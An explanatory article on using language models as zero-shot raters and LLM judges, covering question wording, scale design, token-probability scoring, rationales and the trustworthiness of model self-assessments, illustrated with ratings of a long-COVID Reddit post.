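# Zero-shot ratings and rationales from language models, and how far their self-assessments can be trusted

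## What the model is asked for, and how its answer can be judged

Zero-shot rating means giving a language model a text, a question and a numerical scale, without worked examples, and treating the number it returns as a measurement. Researchers use the method to label data, to grade the output of other models (as an "LLM judge") and to replace survey respondents. They often also ask for a reason, and sometimes for an estimate of how likely the number is to be right. How far these answers can be trusted depends on what they are used as evidence for.

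*Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) collected ratings of posts from Reddit support forums during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ratings covered "appraisals", the psychologists' term for how a person sizes up a situation. In one post, the narrator has heard that vaccinated people with mild infections still get long COVID, and that no vaccine protects against it. Freedom had seemed close, and now they want to stay inside forever. One question was how far the narrator thought that circumstances beyond anyone's control were responsible, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human annotator gave 9, explaining in two sentences that nothing currently protects against long COVID and that this is outside anyone's control, including that of doctors and nurses. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, gave 7. Its explanation was that the narrator's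 tone is helpless, but that they never explicitly make circumstances completely responsible.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the task is still in use. *CAREBench* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same kind of appraisal questions, with an instruction to adopt the narrator's perspective.

The construct here, meaning the property the rating should measure, is what the narrator thought, but nobody asked the narrator. The reference label of 9 is a reader's inference from one paragraph, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record appraisals as readers perceive them. The paper's main text prints the label as 9, while the appendix prints 8 with the same reason. The discrepancy is presumably a slip, but it means GPT-3.5's rating is either two points from the reference label or one.

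### From prompt to rating to reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on everything generated so far:

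p(answer | prompt) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | prompt, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

For the long-COVID question, the prompt contains the post, the question and the scale. If the answer must begin with a number, the digits 1 to 9 should get most of the probability for the first token. Suppose 7 gets 0.55, 8 gets 0.30 and 9 gets 0.10. These probabilities are the model's judgement distribution. The software then picks either the most likely digit or one drawn at random from this distribution. In a random draw, a setting called temperature controls how strongly likely tokens are favoured. The user sees only the chosen digit, not the probabilities.

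The model also generates the reason one token at a time, and each token is now conditional on the 7. If it had drawn an 8, it would have continued from the 8 instead. Zhan and colleagues had the rating come before the reason in most of their tests. Only GPT-3.5 could return both from one prompt, so they asked the other models for the rating first and then included it in a second prompt asking for the reason.

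In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers gave a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. No particular choice existed at that point, because every run had the same transcript and therefore the same model state. The researchers then selected an option by sampling and placed it in the history. The model later preferred that option in about 99% of branches, and its explanations followed it as well. A reason written after a rating may likewise be a reason for whatever number was sampled.

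The model's training helps explain why it answers the question at all. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the usual stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, and a further stage adjusts it towards responses that score well on a reward. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) attributes the ability to handle unseen tasks from instructions alone to instruction tuning, whose training pairs span many kinds of task. This tuning seems to add little knowledge. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), it mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens and connects instructions to what the pretrained model already contains.

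Given the long-COVID post, for example, LLaMA, which has no instruction tuning, repeated the post over and over. The original GPT-3 looped through sentences claiming that the narrator does, and does not, blame circumstances. Instruction tuning does not guarantee a valid answer either. The instruction-tuned Dolly-7B returned a 0, which is not on the scale, and gave as its reason that it was going outside to play with a remote-controlled helicopter.

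Training for good responses also changes what the probabilities mean. Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin. If heads comes up more often than tails, a model that aims to predict correctly should answer "heads" every time, so its token probability for "heads" goes to 1 even though the coin's does not. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports this kind of collapse in GPT-4o. Instructed to output A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model produced A in all 200 calls, yet it described the distribution correctly when asked. The prompt had stated that distribution, so the paper's survey test is stronger evidence. On 100 American opinion questions, asking once for the distribution of answers came much closer to the real results than pooling answers from simulated respondents (a distance of 0.22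 against 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match). So twenty identical 7s for the long-COVID post would be weak evidence that the model rules out an 8.

### Three outputs and four questions

Besides the rating and the rationale, a researcher can ask for the model's stated confidence, which is its own report of how likely its judgement is to be right. For a nine-point rating, the researcher first needs to define "right", which could mean an exact match with the annotator's rating or a rating within one point of it. A stated confidence of 80% could be reasonable under one definition and far off under the other.

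Four questions then apply:

- Does the rating repeat across runs, wordings and scales? This is reliability.
- Does the rating measure the construct? This is validity.
- Does stated confidence track correctness? Judgements with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time (calibration), and right judgements should get higher confidence than wrong ones (discrimination, which researchers usually summarise with a figure called AUROC).
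- Does the rationale name what actually produced the rating? This is faithfulness.

A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. Repeatability is the easiest to achieve. On some appraisal questions, Alpaca-7B and Dolly-12B gave every post the same rating, so their ratings were perfectly repeatable but carried no information about the posts.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a subtler version in seven LLM judges whose task was to detect claims that go beyond their evidence. Some edits altered only format, register or word order, so they should not have changed the verdict. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by deleting a hedge, and three human annotators checked that these changed what the claim asserted. With cut-offs set so that verdicts stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless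 edits, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The paper compares this to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. Robustness tests that use only harmless edits cannot detect this failure, because a judge that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score.

A model can fail even to repeat its own ratings. Changing the design of the scale moves about one text in five into a different category, according to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026).

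Adding more judges does not make a measurement valid. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), the judge was meant to detect false assertions by AI agents, but the scoring covered any incompatible statement, so an agent that merely reported a teammate's error was counted as hallucinating. Three capable judges made the same mistake under that scoring. A similar problem could arise in the Reddit case. Models asked how far circumstances *were* responsible for long COVID, with no mention of the narrator, could all give stable and sensible ratings of the wrong thing.

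The usual evidence for validity is agreement with reference labels, the human judgements that serve as the standard. Three statistics recur:

- Spearman correlation measures how far two sets of ratings put the items in the same order, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance, in scale points, between the model's rating and the reference label.
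- Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters as one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Spearman correlation and mean absolute error can lead to very different judgments of the same model. A model that rated every post exactly two points below the annotator would have a perfect Spearman correlation but a mean absolute error of 2. On a question where most posts deserve about an 8, a model could have a small error by answering 8 every time, even though it couldn't tell the posts apart.

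A model's stated confidence can be as uninformative as a constant rating. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reports that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark. All four models in that comparison got fewer than half of those questions right.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which text came from a teenage author, then explained their reasoning after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy in the blind condition and the highest stated confidence. It was also by far the most likely to diagnose itself. In 68 of 114 sessions its explanation used some form of the word "stereotype", for instance about having taken enthusiasm for sports as a sign of adolescence. The case shows that an articulate explanation can accompany bad judgement.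 The paper goes a little further than the evidence when it concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement, since DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been true.

A convincing reason may also fit more than one rating. The human annotator's two sentences about long COVID appear with a rating of 9 in one place and 8 in another, and they read equally well in both. Checking faithfulness therefore requires changing the supposed cause in an experiment and seeing whether the rating changes.

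### What "the model's underlying assessment" could mean

People who distrust a rating often want to know whether it reflects the model's "real" assessment of the case, but "real assessment" could mean at least three different things.

The judgement distribution is the set of probabilities the model assigns to 7, 8 and 9 before one is drawn. It contains more information than the single digit, but it is a distribution over words. Wagner and Abend point out that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A high probability on "7" could similarly reflect how people write about ratings, as well as the post being rated.

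Another candidate is a disposition that shows up across many answers and choices. Philosophers call a numerical degree of belief a credence, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test for credence from the outside. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and elicited 16 outputs per case: a numerical probability, two answers on ordered scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then asked whether a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 could account for all of them. For yes-or-no decision j the model is

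logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). The positive slope means that a higher z always makes the action more likely.

This worked well for highly capable models. An estimate of z from some outputs ranked the held-out ones correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, and in the best models one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were less coherent, and their decisions shifted when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold. These results support asking a strong model directly if the goal is to learn its disposition. However, the test covered yes-or-no events, and graded ratings of a stranger's state of mind may behave differently.

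The remaining candidate is an internal state. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses a benchmark designed so that the better-looking of two answers is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 LLM judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

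Mukherjee and Sitaram show that information about the right answer can be decoded from the judges, and that editing activations can change a verdict, but not that a judge used this information to reach its own verdict. The advantage also disappeared on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is much closer to rating a Reddit post. Still, two other papers offer some support for a hidden evaluation in single ratings. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces ratings to a shared "latent evaluator" in the middle layers, which feeds a separate late stage that formats the score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that probes recover useful rating signals from models whose token probabilities are poorly calibrated.

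It also matters when an internal state is measured. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity during conversations, and probed the same states before and after the rating question. Where rating and probe were positively and significantly related, probe readings from before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and readings from after it explained 13.6%. The question had changed the state, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much. These were small models reporting on themselves, so the result may not transfer to judgements about a text. Still, it makes the assessment a model had before it was asked harder to measure than it sounds.

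The candidates can give different results on the same items. Kumaran had models answer a question, state their confidence and later choose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, but token probabilities did not show this pattern in most comparisons. A probe on Gemma 4's activations, read before any mention of abstaining, also predicted the choice far better than it predicted correctness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adds that stated confidence and token-based confidence each help to predict abstention even after accounting for the other, so neither simply duplicates the other.

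This result is compatible with the coherence that Smolin and Wilder report, despite the apparent conflict. In both studies, the stated number is informative about the model's later behavior. The model can still be wrong, because it can consistently maintain a rating of 7 that is based on a misreading of the narrator.

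## Wording the question and choosing the scale

A model can misread the question as well as the narrator, but misreading the question is easier to prevent. Before asking for a number, a researcher has to define the construct, specify the viewpoint, label the scale, and decide whether to add a rubric and what to do when the text contains nothing relevant.

### What the question has to settle

Zhan and colleagues asked separately who or what was responsible for causing the situation and who or what was controlling it. The two questions are easy to confuse. The annotator's reason for the 9, that long COVID is outside anyone's control, would fit the control question at least as well. "The situation" is also vague, since it could mean the existence of long COVID or the narrator's retreat indoors.

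Defining the concept helps but may not be enough. When the researcher's definition differs from what the model learned in pretraining, the model may rate the concept it learned instead, according to research reviewed in *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026). Researchers can check for this by including a few texts that would get different ratings under the definition and under everyday usage.

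Evidence conflicts on how much the rest of the wording matters. Hong and colleagues describe a test of 100 prompts, from telegraphic instructions to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, in which the phrasing around the task barely affected the ratings. But Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, found large differences between 20 prompts that were supposed to be equivalent. When GPT-4o mini sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. Liu tested small, older models and had them choose categories instead of ratings, so the result may not carry over. Taking a majority vote over ten wordings raised average accuracy by about 9%, so it is a reasonable precaution when the budget allows.

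Viewpoint has a clearer effect. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models rated distressing situations as less effortful, less unpleasant and less unfair when the prompt was in the third person. People show a similar difference. *CAREBench* has 500 stories rated both by the person who lived through them and by five outside readers, and the readers reported fewer emotions and slightly weaker negative ones. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), all eight models became more resistant to persuasion when they judged as observers. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 responses to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 responses to third-person ones, but with so few responses I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

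The right viewpoint depends on the reference labels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that both human annotators and language models often missed the emotions that writers themselves reported. Zhan and colleagues' labels come from readers, so a prompt for their data should ask what a reader would infer about the narrator. It should also tell the model not to give its own opinion about what causes long COVID.

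The scale points need labels too. Zhan and colleagues labelled only the ends of this scale, 1 ("not at all responsible") and 9 ("completely responsible"). If GPT-3.5's explanation of its rating of 7 is accurate, the word "completely" kept the rating down. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concludes that judges need both score descriptions and reference answers to agree well with humans. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), more detailed criteria made ratings steadier across prompt wordings but hardly improved the judge's ability to tell items apart.

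Scale instructions can also contain assumptions about the data. The prompt in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (absent) to 100 (extreme), forbids rounding to fives and tens, and tells the model that extremes are rare. That may be true of most attributes in most texts, but in a pandemic support forum, where many narrators may blame circumstances entirely, this instruction could pull ratings towards the middle.

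Some texts contain no evidence about the construct. Zhan and colleagues gave annotators a "not mentioned" option, and annotators chose it about 80% of the time for three of the 24 questions, including the one on fairness. The boundary between "not mentioned" and 1 was still unclear. For a post about masks and migraines, both the annotator and GPT-3.5 gave a 1 for other people's control because the narrator doesn't mention anyone else controlling the situation, which is a better reason for choosing "not mentioned" than for giving a 1.

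*Change the Number, Change the Answer* told models to rate political leaning at the midpoint when evidence was absent, mixed or unclear. A sentence about the weather would then get the same rating as a carefully balanced one about taxes. A separate option for questions that don't apply keeps the two cases distinct, but a model can choose it correctly and still rate poorly. Alpaca-7B matched GPT-3.5 at recognising when a question didn't apply (both had an F1 score of 0.918, where 1 is perfect), but its ratings barely correlated with the annotators'.

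A rubric goes further than a definition by dividing the construct into criteria, but this may help less than expected. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. It also cites work on essay scoring and instruction following in which examples and added context tended to help, while more complex rubrics did worse. When Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a three-step procedure for weighing a baseball fan's overall verdict against their complaints, the share of predicted ratings within one point of the fan's own rose only from 67% to 69%. For a single, fairly narrow construct such as the one in the long-COVID question, a definition and labelled scale points are a sensible place to start.

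### A sample prompt

The following zero-shot prompt applies these choices to the Reddit data. It is an illustration, and nobody has validated it against the human labels.

```
Read the post below. The narrator describes an experience
during the COVID-19 pandemic.

QUESTION
How far did the narrator believe that circumstances beyond
anyone's control had caused the situation?

"The situation" means the main problem the narrator describes. "Circumstances beyond anyone's control" means causes such as luck or the weather, not choices made by the narrator or by other people. The rating should reflect what caused the situation, not who could change it now.

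VIEWPOINT
Infer the narrator's belief from the post, as a careful reader
would. Do not rate your own belief or the medical facts.

SCALE
1 = not at all: such circumstances played no part
3 = slightly: a minor cause
5 = moderately: one important cause among several
7 = mostly: the main cause, but not the only one
9 = completely: the only cause
Use 2, 4, 6 and 8 for cases in between.

If the post does not show what the narrator believed about the matter being rated, the model should answer NOT MENTIONED rather than 1 or 5.

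POST
{post}

Answer with one whole number from 1 to 9, or NOT MENTIONED.
```

The examples of luck and weather come from the annotators' instructions. Adding "a virus" to the examples would largely decide the long-COVID case in advance. The new labels also change the task slightly, so human annotators would need to use the same definitions for a fair comparison.

### How much the scale changes the rating

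*Change the Number, Change the Answer* tested what happens when everything in a prompt stays the same except the scale. Its 16 scales combine three design elements:

- Format: continuous (any number in the range) or ordinal (whole numbers only).
- Range: 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- Sign: signed scales centred on 0, such as −5 to 5, or unsigned scales without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model used both a zero-shot prompt and a rubric prompt.

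To compare scales, the researchers converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. If text i gets rating r on scale s, which runs from a to b, the normalised score is

z(i, s) = (r − a) / (b − a)

They then compared pairs of scales, s and t, that differed in only one design element. The mean shift over N texts is

shift(s, t) = (1/N) Σᵢ |z(i, s) − z(i, t)|

For the second measure they divided the normalised range into low (below 1/3), middle (1/3 to 2/3) and high (above 2/3), and counted the texts that changed category:

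switching(s, t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[category of z(i, s) ≠ category of z(i, t)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the categories differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a model rates a comment 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The normalised scores are (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 and 4/10 = 0.40, a shift of 0.15 that moves the comment from low to middle. A bigger shift can leave the category unchanged. Ratings of 4 on the first scale and 10 on the second normalise to 0.75 and 1.00, a shift of 0.25, but both are high.

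Averaged over all tasks, models and prompts, the three design elements had similar effects:

| Element changed | Mean shift | Texts changing category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

One change in the scale moves scores by about a tenth of the range. Category switching varied widely with the construct being rated, at 8 to 10% for sentiment, 13 to 15% for political leaning and 29 to 40% for toxicity.

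Rounding explains some of this. A three-point ordinal scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, so if the underlying scores were spread evenly across the range, rounding would shift them by 0.125 on average. The actual shift between the continuous and ordinal versions of the three-point scales was 0.146. On 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013, but the actual shift was 0.078. Run-to-run variation probably contributes too, since none of the pairs compares a scale with itself.

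Rubrics made almost no difference to this instability. The toxicity rubric had the model score insults, threats, profanity and other dimensions before giving an overall rating. For every design element, the results with rubrics were within 0.007 of the zero-shot results on both measures. This suggests that the instability comes from translating a judgement into a number, since clearer criteria should have helped if the criteria were the cause. More reasoning didn't solve it either. In the three open models, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting cut switching by 2.6 percentage points for changes of sign and 1.1 for changes of format, with no clear effect for range.

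*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-5-mini graded answers on 13 scales. Of the scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those given on a 0-to-5 scale. Unusual ranges caused the largest changes, with 24.0% of scores moving that far on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Averages can hide these changes. On IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, switching from 0–5 to 0–100 changed the average score by only 0.7 points but moved 24.2% of individual scores by more than 10. A scale may therefore be adequate for estimating an average but risky for classifying individual posts.

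### Unipolar and bipolar constructs

Toxicity is a unipolar construct, meaning that it runs from absent to extreme. Political leaning and sentiment are bipolar, with opposite poles and a neutral point between them. A signed scale suits a bipolar construct because 0 can stand for neutral, but a negative number has no clear meaning for a unipolar construct.

On signed scales, the models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", even though the prompt assigned the absence of toxicity to the lowest score. A model that counts up from 0 might give a mildly toxic comment a 2 whether the scale runs from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that score is 0.20 on the first scale, which is low, but 0.70 on the second, which is high. The overall results fit this explanation. On continuous signed scales, 47 to 52% of comments came out as highly toxic, compared with 12 to 22% on continuous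 unsigned ones.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found the same bias relative to human ratings. The study tested ten models with four scales and three levels of prompt detail. On the −3-to-3 scale, judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. Longer prompts that spelled out the scale reduced the problem, so detailed instructions can help with this confusion even if rubrics don't make ratings stable in general. Those prompts also included worked examples, so they were not zero-shot.

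*Change the Number, Change the Answer* recommends using unsigned scales for unipolar constructs, with the lowest point meaning absence, and repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale. Responsibility is unipolar, so 1 to 9 is a reasonable choice for the long-COVID question, while −4 to 4 would probably cause problems. The same Reddit questionnaire asks whether the narrator expected things to get worse or better, which is bipolar. A 5 on that question means neutral, whereas a 5 for responsibility means a moderate amount, so an average across both questions would have no clear meaning.

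### Which scale agrees best with people?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models with people on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales, and both groups could use fractions. The researchers averaged the ratings within each group and measured agreement between the averages with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

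ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)·MS_E + (k/n)·(MS_R − MS_E))

Here n is the number of items and k the number of raters, which is 2 because each group's average counts as one rater. MS_I measures the variation between items, MS_R the variation between raters, and MS_E the remaining variation. The ICC is 1 when the raters agree perfectly. Unlike Spearman correlation, it penalises a constant gap between raters.

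Overall agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, followed by 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, which covers open-ended answers, and 0–100 did best on STS-B, which covers sentence similarity.

The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is small, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The human raters may also have contributed to the weak result for 0–10. Agreement among the six men was 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 on 0–5, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The study supports 0–5 as a sensible default but does not show that it is always the best scale.

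Other evidence is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) came slightly closer to human ratings than coarser ones (1 to 7 and −3 to 3), with a mean absolute error of 0.44 against 0.55. But the coarser pair includes the signed scale that inflated toxicity, and both coarser scales allow only whole numbers, while the human benchmark is an average that can fall between them. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* includes a supplementary comparison with human labels, in which 3-point ordinal scales gave the lowest correlations for sentiment, but agreement on political leaning was better with 3 points than with 21.

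These results are compatible with the finding that ratings are unstable across scales. Li and colleagues asked which scale brings models' ratings closest to people's, whereas *Change the Number, Change the Answer* asked whether a model's ratings stay the same when the scale changes. Ratings on a 0-to-5 scale could match human ratings best and still differ from ratings on a 0-to-10 scale. Li and colleagues' data show both effects, since their models were less consistent across scales on open-ended tasks than on judgements such as sentence similarity.

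When the texts already have human labels, the simplest choice is to keep the annotators' scale and rerun a sample on another one. With new data, the researcher can first try two or three scales on a small set of human-rated texts. The choice also depends on how much precision the study needs. On the 1-to-9 scale, GPT-3.5's 7 for the long-COVID post normalises to 0.75, and the annotator's 8 or 9 to 0.875 or 1.00. A study with only three categories would count all of these scores as high and record no disagreement.

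## Extracting the score, placing the rationale and repeating the question

GPT-3.5's rating of 7 for the long-COVID post doesn't show how close the model came to answering 8 or 9. A researcher can recover some of that information from the token probabilities, or by asking the same question several times. Asking for a reason before the rating complicates both methods, because the rating then depends on which reason the model happens to write.

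### Mode, mean and repeated sampling

Suppose a model rates two posts on a scale from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.35 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.63 |

The simplest score is the mode, the rating with the highest probability, which is 3 for both posts. The probability-weighted mean uses the whole distribution:

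mean = Σₛ s · p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of rating s. For post A this is 1(0.05) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.40) + 4(0.35) + 5(0.10) = 3.35. Post B comes out higher, at 3.63, because the model gives a 30% chance to a 5. The mean loses information too. For post B, a 4 is less likely than either a 3 or a 5, so 3.63 falls between two competing readings of the post. It is worth saving the distribution as well as the score.

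The third method is to run the prompt k times and average the ratings. At temperature 1 this average approaches the mean as k grows, but slowly. Single ratings of these posts have standard deviations of 0.96 and 1.06, so an average of five runs would typically be off by 0.4 to 0.5 points, more than the 0.28-point gap between the posts. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 100 runs per post, whereas one call per post is enough to compute the mean when the token probabilities are visible.

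There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the mean. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, set out the standard argument. If Y is the human rating and a is the score the researcher reports, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The first term doesn't depend on a, so the best choice is a = E[Y]. If the model's probabilities matched the spread of human ratings for post A, reporting 3 would give an expected squared error of 1.05 and reporting 3.35 would give 0.93. The mode is still the best choice for matching a human rating exactly, and the median minimizes mean absolute error. For both posts the median is also 3.

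That argument rests on a strong assumption. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 200 identical answers to a 70–30 instruction, which shows that token probabilities can be far from the distribution they should represent. Whether the mean helps in practice therefore has to be tested.

### Reading the probabilities, or doing without them

Different tokens can express the same rating, for example with and without a leading space, so the researcher should add up their probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes-or-no verdicts and then divides by the total for both verdicts. The same division works for ratings. In the earlier example for the long-COVID post, 7, 8 and 9 had probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.95. Dividing each probability by 0.95 gives a mean rating of 7.53.

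When the prompt also allows NOT MENTIONED, the probability of that answer should be reported separately from the mean rating. If the model gives NOT MENTIONED a probability of 0.60, the mean of the remaining ratings describes only the model's output if it were limited to numbers.

Token probabilities are also harder to use with long scales. The commercial interface in *Auditing the Judge* returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a 1-to-9 scale but may cut off part of a distribution over 0 to 100. A rating such as 73 or 3.5 may also take several tokens, in which case the first token's probabilities don't give the distribution over complete ratings.

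When an interface shows no probabilities, the researcher can sample repeatedly or run an open-weight model locally, where all the probabilities are available. The researcher can also ask the model to state a distribution, which worked better than pooling simulated respondents in Jang and colleagues' survey test. But a stated distribution is a separate self-report and may not match the probabilities behind a single rating.

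### The judgement-distribution study

The main evidence on mode and mean comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which used RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections in which each item has a preferred answer and a worse one. Four judges scored the answers one at a time, scored them in pairs, or simply said which was better. Scores ran from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point for favouring the preferred answer and half a point for a tie. In half the tests, the judge first wrote a brief explanation.

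The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent, for answers scored one at a time:

| Judge | Mode, explanation first | Mode, no explanation | Mean, explanation first | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
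| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Most of the mean's advantage came from breaking ties. Without an explanation, the mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. On those ties, the mean earned 72% and 69% of the available points. When the mode didn't tie, it was about as accurate as the mean. Even on a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's mode tied in 20% of comparisons. The mean should therefore help most when a study ranks posts or correlates their scores with something else, and will probably help less when the study only sorts posts into low, middle and high.

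Explanations often made scoring worse. With the mean as the score, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When they scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 1.4 for the mode. Explanations mostly helped when judges chose directly between two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to choose without explaining.

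Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to scoring to a narrowing of the distribution. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale to 0.3 when an explanation came first. The probability of a rating s, taken over all the reasons t that the model might write, is

p(s | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | prompt) · p(s | prompt, t)

Token probabilities read after one explanation give only the last factor, for that t. Suppose half of the model's possible explanations of the long-COVID post stress that nothing protects against the illness and lead to a 9, while the other half stress that the narrator never explicitly blames circumstances and lead to a 7. After either kind of explanation, nearly all the probability may sit on one digit. The mean would then be close to 9 or 7, and that run would not reveal the disagreement.

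The experiment used one explanation per judgement, which the model generated by taking the most likely token at each step. Wang and colleagues note that they did not test averaging over many explanations. They also tried only one prompt design per setting for eliciting the reasoning. The result therefore shows that one short explanation often made these judges' scores worse, not that reasoning harms judgement in general.

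### What newer models add

The models Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison of mode and mean in 2026 with six judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The mean gave stronger rank correlations with human scores in most usable runs, which extends the finding to newer models, but only small ones.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested the method that works without token probabilities. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of 1,753 questions, a judge wrote a short explanation of each of four answers and then rated that answer from 1 to 10. The judge got a question right only if it scored the best answer higher than the other three.

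Averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and Sonnet's from 72.3% to 82.7%. About 70% of the gain came with the first three runs. Fewer ties contributed to the gain, since ties counted as errors and GPT-5.4's tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Eight runs cost about five times as much as one because the interface charged for the input only once per set of eight. Smaller models gained more. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 nano reached 71.4%, nearly the accuracy of a single run of the full model, at 0.4 times the cost.

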